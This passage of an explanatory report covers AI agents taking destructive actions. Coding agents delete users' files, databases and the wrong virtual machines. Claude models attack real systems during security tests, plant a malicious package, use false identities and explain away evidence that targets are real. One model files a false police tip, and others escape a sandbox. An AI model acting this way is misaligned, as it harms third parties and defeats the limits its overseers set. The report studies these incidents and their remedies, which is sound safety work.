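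Willison (2026) quotes an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who had looked into "a handful of reports". The model tried to point $HOME, which stands for the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, but then deleted the personal folder by mistake. Such a change often lasts for only one command or session, so a later command can refer to the personal folder again. Printing the folder's full path just before deleting it would have revealed the error. The explanation fits the loss on Shumer's Mac better than Lemos's, because a production database usually runs on another machine. The Decoder describes the two developers' files as irreversibly deleted.

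OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a clearer case of misjudged ownership from the company's own use of the model. A user authorized the deletion of three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, couldn't find those names where it looked. Without asking, it instead stopped the programs running on machines 5, 6 and 7 and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. The model didn't need to investigate to see that these were the wrong machines, because the names didn't match. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to the model "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited".

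The largest alleged loss has the weakest evidence, because the claim comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported in September that Anthropic's Claude Code had removed 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds.

### Rewarding Codex for leaving other people's edits alone

OpenAI had started training against this kind of error before these incidents. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published in February 2026, reports that OpenAI's Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits during a task. For example, somebody else may change a file while an agent is halfway through rewriting the program. The change doesn't fit the agent's plan, and undoing it is presumably the quickest way to continue.

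OpenAI recreated this situation during reinforcement learning. A second model played the user and made conflicting edits while the agent worked. The agent earned a reward if it finished without reverting them. The reward did not require the agent to ask about the edits, so OpenAI also added an instruction to clarify conflicts with the user before continuing.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes an additional, harder exercise, in which the agent had to undo its own changes after a long stretch of work while leaving a simulated user's work in place. Because the task requires deletion, the agent can't succeed by avoiding it and has to keep track of which changes are its own.

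OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives scores for four models, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Undoes its own changes perfectly | Preserves the user's work while undoing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model with the new training, improved on the first test and got worse on the other two. Learning to leave a user's edits alone during ordinary work apparently didn't carry over to cleaning up. The second exercise helped much more, but GPT-5.5 improved further mostly at removing its own changes. Its score for preserving the user's work rose only from 0.53 to 0.57. If that score is a share of runs, the model still damaged the user's work in 43% of them, although OpenAI chose difficult cases.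 When OpenAI replayed samples of its own coding work, GPT-5.5 treated existing work as its own more often than GPT-5.4 did.

The scores for GPT-5.6 aren't comparable with these because OpenAI tested and released the earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, but trained GPT-5.6 to work without those instructions. The test puts a user's changes where the agent is working and measures whether the agent overwrites them. The second column counts only runs in which the agent preserved the changes and completed the task correctly.

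| Model | Avoids overwriting | Avoids overwriting and completes the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI describes Sol's avoidance score as slightly below GPT-5.5's. By these scores, Sol overwrote data in 17% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 12%, so Sol did so about 40% more often. The two models are equal on the combined score, which an agent can't raise by doing nothing, and both fail more than half the time.

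OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, released in September, was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in realistic browsing and workplace tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

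### What outside tests have found

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark of harmless tasks in which an agent can do damage by going further than the user asked, and compares Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. Before accepting a task, the researchers test it with three scripted agents that differ in recklessness. A more reckless agent has to trigger every trap that a more careful one does, which confirms that the task distinguishes between them. The researchers also log every route by which an agent could take a forbidden action, so that no damage goes undetected.

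In one of the paper's examples, three of the four agents destroyed a file called .env.old. Programmers often keep passwords and settings in .env files, so this could have been a leftover or the only record of a working configuration. The example shows that the problem isn't limited to one company's model, but not how often agents make this mistake.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) makes the request the source of doubt. It takes a safe task and rewords it slightly to be vaguer or leave more to the agent's judgement. A hidden program then checks whether the agent caused a specific kind of damage. Vague requests are a realistic risk, since OpenAI warns that "clean the folder" can lead to permanent deletion.

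A third test measures whether agents point out a conflict. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) ran 14 agent configurations through six scenarios, three times each, with nobody approving their actions. In two scenarios, the user insisted on something that the project's own documentation contradicted. Claude Code mentioned the contradiction in all six of its replies, while Codex went along with the user in all six without mentioning it. Six replies is a small sample. An agent that went along with the user 39% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of mentioning the contradiction in all six. Despite Claude's good result here, Claude models destroyed two databases in cases where no user's claim contradicted the documentation.

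Scores are much higher in OpenAI's own tests of whether models ask for confirmation. When a written policy told GPT-5.6 Sol which computer actions needed confirmation, it scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 in general. Models can evidently follow such a list well, but the agents in the July incidents had trouble recognising that their action belonged on one.

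### Keeping the agent away from the data

Crane argues that the remedy has to come from outside the model. He wants tokens that permit only one kind of operation, backups stored away from the data, and confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. He considers written instructions advisory, since his agent already had some.

However, the rule that the agent quoted back to him only prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule's literal wording didn't cover deleting a storage volume. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gives a broader rule that requires confirmation before an agent deletes files or drops database tables. It also forbids using destructive actions as a shortcut around an obstacle, which is what happened at PocketOS. Even this rule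 might not have saved the website's database, because an agent that thinks it is comparing two structures has no reason to apply it.

Technical limits don't depend on the agent's understanding. In *The Agentic Blast Radius*, Vaughan (2026) makes this case for Codex, whose protections include a sandbox (a barrier around what the agent can reach), approval settings and automatic checks for dangerous commands. By default, the sandbox blocks network access and confines edits to the current project, so it would have protected a home folder. Sottiaux found that the deletions most commonly happened when users had turned the protections off, which supports Vaughan's case.

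Tool servers often don't ask for confirmation either. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined tools that AI agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside services. A search program found 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, but a closer look at 40 software projects found that it had missed 83% of their destructive tools. After correcting for this, the study estimates that 90% of destructive tools (95% interval 82 to 95%) run without server-side confirmation. The study also has a category for tools that ask for confirmation but accept it from the model itself, the weakness Crane wants to exclude.

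The remedies would have worked differently in each incident.

| Incident | Narrower access | Separate backups | Confirmation by a person | A model that treats unknown data as someone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS database | Prevents it | Limit the loss | Prevents it | Prevents it, if the agent checks the volume or asks |
| Website database | Prevents it, if the agent works on a copy | Recovered most of the data | Helps only if the person notices the address | Helps only if the agent knows that the command empties the shadow |
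| Home folder | Prevents it | Restore the files | Prevents it, if the person reads the command | Fails if the agent is sure the folder is its own |
| Virtual machines 5 to 7 | Prevents it, if access covers only machines 1 to 3 | May miss unsaved work | Prevents it | Prevents it |

Narrower access has the best record in the table, but somebody has to set it up correctly beforehand. Crane didn't know how much access his token gave, and the website's developer wanted the agent to repair the live database. People also loosen restrictions that get in their way. OpenAI released the cloud version of Codex with no network access, then made it optional because users wanted to choose. Sandboxes can also fail. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) recounts how two OpenAI models escaped one during a test in July by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability.

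Access limits are least useful when the agent and its user work in the same place. An agent that may edit a project can overwrite what its user has just typed there, and OpenAI trains its models to handle this situation. If the Reddit post about the 48,218 files is true, those files were also inside a live project, so a sandbox that confined the agent to that project might have allowed the deletion.

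### Teaching the agent to leave it alone

Training can protect data that no administrator thought to protect, but even a low failure rate means many failures over enough cases. Vaughan cites OpenAI's figures from an internal simulation, in which Sol behaved destructively in 0.019% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 0.003%. At those rates, Sol would act destructively about 190 times in a million similar cases, and GPT-5.5 about 30 times.

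Developers also have a reason to train agents to ask fewer questions. OpenAI advertises that GPT-5.5 "asks for less guidance", and it tests its models for unnecessary requests for confirmation, which it treats as a way of avoiding work. People do answer carelessly when they are asked too many questions, but an agent that learns to ask less overall may also ask less about the files that matter.

After the July deletions, OpenAI used both kinds of remedy. According to the site 0dev, the company told Codex not to reuse system variables such as $HOME, strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletions and added safety training.

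OpenAI's test of unintended behaviour during computer use allows a rough comparison of the two. The software company Tenten reports the results with and without Auto-Review, which automatically checks the agent's actions before it takes them.

| Model | Without Auto-Review | With Auto-Review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Adding Auto-Review to the older model, Sol, removed about 80% of the unintended behaviour, and switching to the newer model, Astra, without Auto-Review removed about 89%. Using Astra with Auto-Review removed about 92%. If Auto-Review had caught the same share of Astra's errors as of Sol's, Astra's rate would have fallen to about 0.5% instead of 1.8%. The errors that remain after better training seem harder for Auto-Review to catch, so a company can't assume that two safeguards will together remove as many errors as their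 separate results suggest. The test covers many kinds of behaviour besides data loss, and OpenAI ran it on its own models.

Training also does little when the agent has no doubt. In the home folder case, the model mistook the folder for a temporary one of its own, so respect for other people's data would not have protected it. In the case of machines 5 to 7, by contrast, Sol could see that they weren't the ones the user had named, so a stronger habit of asking would have been enough.

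A stricter rule would let an agent delete only what it can show it created, and require it to ask about everything else. The agent would then have had to ask before deleting the home folder or .env.old, even if nobody had identified them. GPT-5.5's score of 0.57 suggests that models are still poor at remembering what they made, but ordinary software could keep a list of what an agent creates and block it from deleting anything else. The software would have to compare full paths and addresses, since a name like $HOME can refer to different locations in different commands. It would also have to recognize which commands delete things, or it would not block "migrate diff".

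## Claude in 2026: real systems taken for simulated ones

The coding agents that destroyed data had each misjudged a particular folder, database or machine. In 2026, four of Anthropic's Claude models made a broader mistake during security tests when they broke into real organisations' computers and treated the computers as part of the exercise.

Each model was playing capture the flag, in which the player breaks into a machine to find a hidden piece of information called the flag. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, had invented the targets. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also set no limit on where to look for the flag. Anthropic ran the tests without the safeguards that block hacking in its released models, in order to measure what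 the models could do.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on 30 July. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped from a test. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth and analysed the models' behaviour in detail. By then Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

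| Model | How it came to attack a real system | What it did | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded and changed users' records | It lost access |
| Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store of Python software, to trap the fictional company | 15 outside systems ran the package, and the model entered a security company's database | The session ran out of time |
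| Internal research model | Its target shut down partway through, so it looked for others | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It cut off its own target by accident | Entered an outside machine and read one person's details | It used up its allowance of text |

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Other people's precautions therefore limited the damage, but some of it was irreversible, because a company can't undo the exposure of its users' records.

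### Two explanations, six weeks apart

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models' mistaken belief that their targets were simulated. The models had been given false information about their surroundings, and such tests often use realistic targets, so a target's realism was not clear evidence that it was real. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. It found it hopeful that the newest of the three models was the only one that stopped when it recognised a real target, but warned against concluding much from three isolated cases.

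A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment failures, and the September assessment examined both. *Biased reasoning* means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is already doing. *Recklessness* means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

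The remedy depends on the explanation. Accurate instructions and a closed network would be enough if a false belief was the whole problem, but models that also explain away evidence remain dangerous wherever somebody leaves a network open by mistake. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the summer's incidents at several organisations was a lack of monitoring. That may be the quickest thing to fix, but it doesn't explain why the models carried on.

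### How Mythos 5 read the signs

Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that PyPI's bot defences looked like the real internet. In its next piece of reasoning, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", then concluded that it was in a simulation. Its reasons were that it didn't recognise the certificates securing its connections, although they were genuine, and that the systems showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged.

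Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly. It showed fresh copies of the model each output from the run separately, without the earlier context, and asked whether the output pointed to a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only three outputs, about 1%, as real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

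Part of this gap comes from the method, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. But even if the model had privately judged every output in that 27% to be real, the total would be only 28%. Anthropic had also assured the original model that there was no internet access, which gave it a good reason to expect a simulation, and the copies did not have this assurance.

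That reason should have weakened as the evidence accumulated. Suppose the assurance justified odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each output was only twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent outputs would then make the two possibilities about equally likely, and the run contained nearly 1,900 actions.

The calculation fails if the outputs aren't independent, and under Mythos 5's theory they weren't. It described its surroundings as "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". A perfect copy of the internet would produce the same outputs as the original, so no output could refute the theory. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can't rule out its disastrous twin world either, but it plans for that world. Mythos 5 instead concluded that it was in the world where its plan was harmless.

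In five places, Mythos 5 considered both possibilities, but only to note that its next step would *work* whether the internet was real or simulated. It never systematically tested which it was.

### A doubt that faded

Anthropic paused the transcript at many points in the run and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers shortly after it committed to its plan, about 15% by action 250, and almost none when it published the package around action 1,400. The evidence that the internet was real grew over the same period.

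The pattern was uneven. The software condensed the earlier transcript twice during the run to save space. The acknowledgements fell to almost nothing after the first time and jumped to about 40% after the second. The model's record of its work apparently influenced its answers, but it is unclear from these two results how.

Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of cases when asked normally, and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that no operator would read. When it admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated, and in 7% it stopped or reduced its actions.

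In one exchange, the model put the chance that the target was real at 5%. Asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. It added that its immediate step, registering an account, did no harm in itself. That was a fair point, but it didn't apply to the rest of the plan.

Neither figure would justify the plan. Under the first section's rule for an agent with nobody to ask, a 5% chance of harm is acceptable only if the harm is less than 19 times as bad as success is good, and a 1% chance only if it is less than 99 times as bad. The plan risked running malicious code on strangers' computers to get a flag in an exercise.

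### More evidence, the same actions

Anthropic next tested whether changing the evidence would change the model's behaviour. It edited the transcript just before a decision, let Mythos 5 continue for several turns, and repeated this many times. Some edits added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, and others added signs of a simulation.

At action 67, one of the decision points, the model was about to commit to uploading the package. It said the target might be real in about 11% of replays with the transcript unchanged, and in 88% with added evidence pointing to a real target. Yet it took actions outside the test's boundaries in about 45% of replays in both conditions, and in about the same share when the added evidence pointed to a simulation. In one replay with evidence pointing to a real target, it said it was "proceeding regardless".

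At action 58, when the model was only exploring and had not yet done any harm, the rate of such actions was higher, between 74% and 89%, and again didn't clearly depend on the evidence. At action 67, a cue made the model say the right thing most of the time but didn't change what it did, so the problem was more than a failure to notice.

When Anthropic added a line stating that a host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The model evidently distinguished between real and simulated targets, but it held back only when the evidence left no doubt. An agent that plans for the worst plausible case would have stopped much earlier.

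These replays are limited because the model continues from a transcript in which it has already begun a course of action, and because the added evidence can't perfectly reproduce a live system. Other language models graded most of the results, and Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

Anthropic also checked whether the model's words matched its internal activity, using a tool that translates that activity into text. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the translation indicated that they were real. The tool sometimes invents things, so Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

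### Reminders wear off within a few turns

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 kept going partly because it had already started. Anthropic therefore inserted a message shortly before harmful actions, stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that the model should not touch any others.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
| --- | --- |
| Immediately before the decision | 90% |
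| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

In all four cases, the model could still read the reminder in the transcript, but a few turns of its own activity halved the reminder's effect. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and internal-model incidents.

The result is worrying for long tasks, since a rule in the opening instructions may be hundreds of turns away when it matters. But the decline slows, from 35 percentage points over the first turn to 5 over the third, so some of the effect may last. In the experiment, the rule also came after the model had formed its plan. A limit stated at the start might have prevented the plan, and Anthropic thinks clear limits would probably have kept the models off the internet.

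Anthropic now advises testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". This is sensible because an instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the network, whereas a claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to call everything it finds a simulation.

### The model that stopped, and the exit it lacked

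The internal research model had looked like the best-behaved of the three in July. When its target disappeared, it reasoned for about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) about whether the internet was real, and it ran tests. Some results, such as implausibly fast replies, suggested a simulation, but most indicated that the internet was real. It still concluded that it was inside a sealed replica.

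The model's reading of the evidence was biased, though less severely than Mythos 5's. A separate copy judged 66% of the observations from this period to be signs of a real internet, whereas the model itself had labelled 31% that way. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time. Unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted the bias when asked.

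Later the model came across the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. Anthropic reran the model from this point, for up to ten actions each time, and it backed off in only 5.5% of runs. When Anthropic replaced the name with an obviously fictional one, the model never backed off, so the real name did have an effect. But the model stopped so rarely even with the real name that its original decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, was probably luck.

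How much luck was involved depends on whether the model's successive decisions are independent, which Anthropic doesn't know. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would still be attacking after 120 actions in about half of all runs. If its decisions are closely linked, a model that doesn't stop early might never stop.

Allowing the model to quit made a much larger difference. In another set of replays, the instructions let it end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible and it gave a valid reason. The model gave up within four turns in every replay that started from the point where its target had disappeared, and within ten turns in 40% of those that started later, when it was deliberating about the internet.

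The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon the task without any such prompting. After cutting off its own target, it recognised that the task was impossible and used a command to abort, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. It tried to give up seven more times before and during its attack on the outside machine. Designers have to give an agent a working way to stop if it is to take the conservative action.

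### Opus 4.7 knew the company was real

Mythos 5 and the internal model misclassified the systems they had reached. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real but attacked it anyway. Its reasoning described a real website with real users, and when asked, it described the company as real in 89% of answers. But in 75% of answers it also claimed to have authorisation, because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the name matched.

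An agent can therefore be unsure whether it has permission to act, as well as what kind of entity it is dealing with. A locksmith can see that a building is a house without knowing whether the person on the doorstep owns it. Resolving these two doubts requires different evidence, as Anthropic found when it edited the Opus 4.7 transcript.

| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Total that acted on the real site |
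| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing a business registered years ago | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made almost no difference, since it confirmed something the model already treated as true. The notice on the site reduced the more serious actions by about 90%, and the operator's note ended all contact. This is more reassuring than the results for Mythos 5, because the notice changed the model's behavior even though it wasn't an order. But most companies don't post notices for AI models that have left a test environment.

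Without such a notice, Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. But when Anthropic asked who exactly had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not.

Its estimates were also uncertain enough to justify stopping. When asked what the site was, it gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and 25% to an unrelated real company. With a 25% chance of harm and nobody to ask, the first section's rule permits an action only if the harm is less than three times as bad as success is good.

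The results for Mythos 5 suggest that when an agent is unsure what kind of system it is dealing with, it may be better to settle whether the agent has permission to act on the system than what the system is. Realistic evidence didn't change the model's actions, but a plain statement of scope stopped it in 90% of replays when the statement came last. The statement didn't mention whether the other systems were real. An agent that stays within a list of permitted systems doesn't have to know what everything else is, much as a coding agent that deletes only its own files doesn't have to know who owns the others.

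### A British test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in July. It had given models internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) were affected. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

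This incident weakens the July explanation because AISI had deliberately opened the connection, whereas Anthropic had wrongly told its models it was closed. A flaw in some of AISI's instructions made the model think the challenge had no legitimate solution, which may have led it to try other routes. But the model also acted this way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge.

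AISI said in August that it could not be certain what the model had understood. Its researchers then recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its human targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

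This is useful support for Anthropic's September account, which otherwise rests on the company's study of its own products. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also agreed to investigate the four incidents from Anthropic's tests, initially for eight weeks. Its researchers published a related review on 20 October, separate from that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is fairly light and is based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and made no redactions.

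### Repeating the incidents in simulation

A handful of transcripts can't show how often a model would behave this way, so Anthropic built two simulated versions of the situation. In one, a model plays capture the flag on an imitation internet, and the only solution lies outside the stated scope. In the other, a model has an ordinary programming or data task that it can't finish without testing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox. A language model acting as an automated auditor runs the scenarios and tries to provoke bad behaviour.

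| Model | Did something severely harmful in capture the flag | Tried to leave the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

"Severely harmful" covers acts such as deceiving a person, planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5's figure in the first column is far from the other models' figures. Anthropic also describes it as the model most likely to try to leave the sandbox, but by these figures Sonnet 4.6 tried more often.

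This test is hard to interpret because the environment really is simulated, so a model that says so is correct. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they had said that the environment was a simulation. They may have noticed real flaws in it, such as messages supposedly from people that read like the work of the language model that wrote them. In that case nobody was in danger, and the models' judgement was sound. Or they may share Mythos 5's habit of concluding that an environment is simulated when a task is impossible. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

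The doubt is smaller for Mythos 5 itself, because it had said the same thing on the real internet and been wrong. In 24% of its harmful runs in the simulation, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided the people were bots or actors. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has said it is in a simulation. This seems right for any model that can't reliably tell a simulation from a real system.

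The percentages are harder to interpret because the auditor was looking for misbehavior, and nobody knows how often ordinary tasks are both impossible and vague about permission. In AISI's runs on the real internet, Mythos 5 overstepped 21% of the time rather than 82%, but the task and the measure were different.

Anthropic also gave the newer models the original transcripts, which contained genuine signs that the internet was real, and checked whether the models would proceed on the next turn. Mythos 5.1 held back in roughly 75 to 85% of replays across the three incidents. Opus 5 held back every time at Mythos 5's decision point, about half the time at Opus 4.7's, and almost never at the internal model's. Each model was continuing from another model's actions, so the results are only a rough guide to what it would do on its own.

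### Training a model to accept failure

Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning. But it found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts because it took its surroundings to be simulated. Many of these episodes came from faulty computer tasks with no proper solution. In one, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's card and reasoned that this was fine in a sandbox.

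The surroundings in those episodes *were* simulated. Anthropic raises the possibility that a model trained on mock websites may learn to assume a simulation whenever it is unsure. That guess would be well calibrated during training but badly wrong in a novel situation, such as a test accidentally connected to the internet. However, the excuses became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, so the training did not obviously reward them.

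There is better evidence about what reduces the problem. Anthropic had designed training exercises with impossible tasks, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these exercises, and another without them but with a penalty for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and safety tests at the time showed only a small difference, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake.

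In a later experiment, Anthropic continued training from a midway checkpoint of Mythos 5 with a wider range of such exercises. It then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10.

| Version | Average score | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Midway through training | 5.2 | 6 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 | 4 |
| Trained with more of the exercises | 2.8 | 2 |

The added exercises more than doubled the improvement over the rest of training. This supports the idea that a model can learn when to give up, although the penalty for questions may account for some of the difference between the last two rows.

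However, less biased reasoning may not be enough to prevent harm. Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 on this scale, but it did severe harm in 21% of the simulated capture-the-flag runs, while Mythos 5 did so in 82%. The scenarios differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the amount of harm also depends on how drastically a model acts once its reasoning has produced an excuse.

### A false tip to the police

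A model can also do harm on a real website without trying to break into anything. On 18 July, Anthropic had its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in and submitted the site's tip form.

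Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the message the model wrote in the form: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the fields for a name and contact details empty. The message would have been a reasonable example of how somebody might use the form if the page had been a mock-up, but the site was real, which made it a false statement about a murder.

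The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the case with others in which Claude submitted sensitive forms it should not have. The report rates the behaviour it describes as significantly less severe than the break-ins and says the known cases had minimal impact.

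That is a fair description of the outcome, but the outcome was due to a spam filter. The model could have completed nearly all of the exercise without sending anything to anyone by filling in every field and stopping before the last click. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access for models during testing.

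## Whether stronger models hold back more or less

Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip, is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Mythos 5, which took most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's test, is one of its larger ones. Two cases can't show whether models become more or less careful as they improve. Three claims about this are easy to confuse. The first is that capability itself makes models less cautious, perhaps because a more capable model can find more ways to carry on. The second is that models lose caution because of the training that makes them capable, in which case different training could restore it. The third is that recent models have become more careful only when they suspect a test.

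### Questions that have no answer

The simplest way for a language model to hold back is to decline to answer a question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but leaves out the dog's weight.

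The benchmark covers six kinds of question, shown here with made-up examples.

| Kind | Why a model should abstain | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows, and more detail wouldn't help | What did its builders call Stonehenge? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who holds the marathon record now? |
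| Subjective | The answer depends on who is asking | Is it nicer to live by the sea? |
| Underspecified context | The problem lacks a fact it needs | A train leaves at noon. How far has it gone by three? |
| Underspecified intent | The user could mean several things | What is the population of Springfield? |

The last two kinds are most like an unclassified entity, because the missing fact exists and somebody could supply it. The researchers made some of these questions by deleting the information before the final sentence of a mathematics or science problem. For example, "Tom has 12 eggs and breaks 3. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?"

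A model counted as abstaining if it refused, added a caveat, asked for clarification or said that something was missing. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Another language model judged the replies, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked, so small differences between models don't mean much.

Models did well on questions with no known answer and struggled with the other five kinds. Average abstention was almost the same across the three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), even though the largest is far better than the smallest at most other things. This is fairly direct evidence against the claim that capability itself erodes caution, but it doesn't support the hope that capability brings caution either.

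### The drop after training for reasoning

Training models to reason at length did make them abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were unsure, but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models could internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but failed to abstain on the unsolvable ones. Similarly, Mythos 5 wrote that its plan was "NOT okay" and then carried it out.

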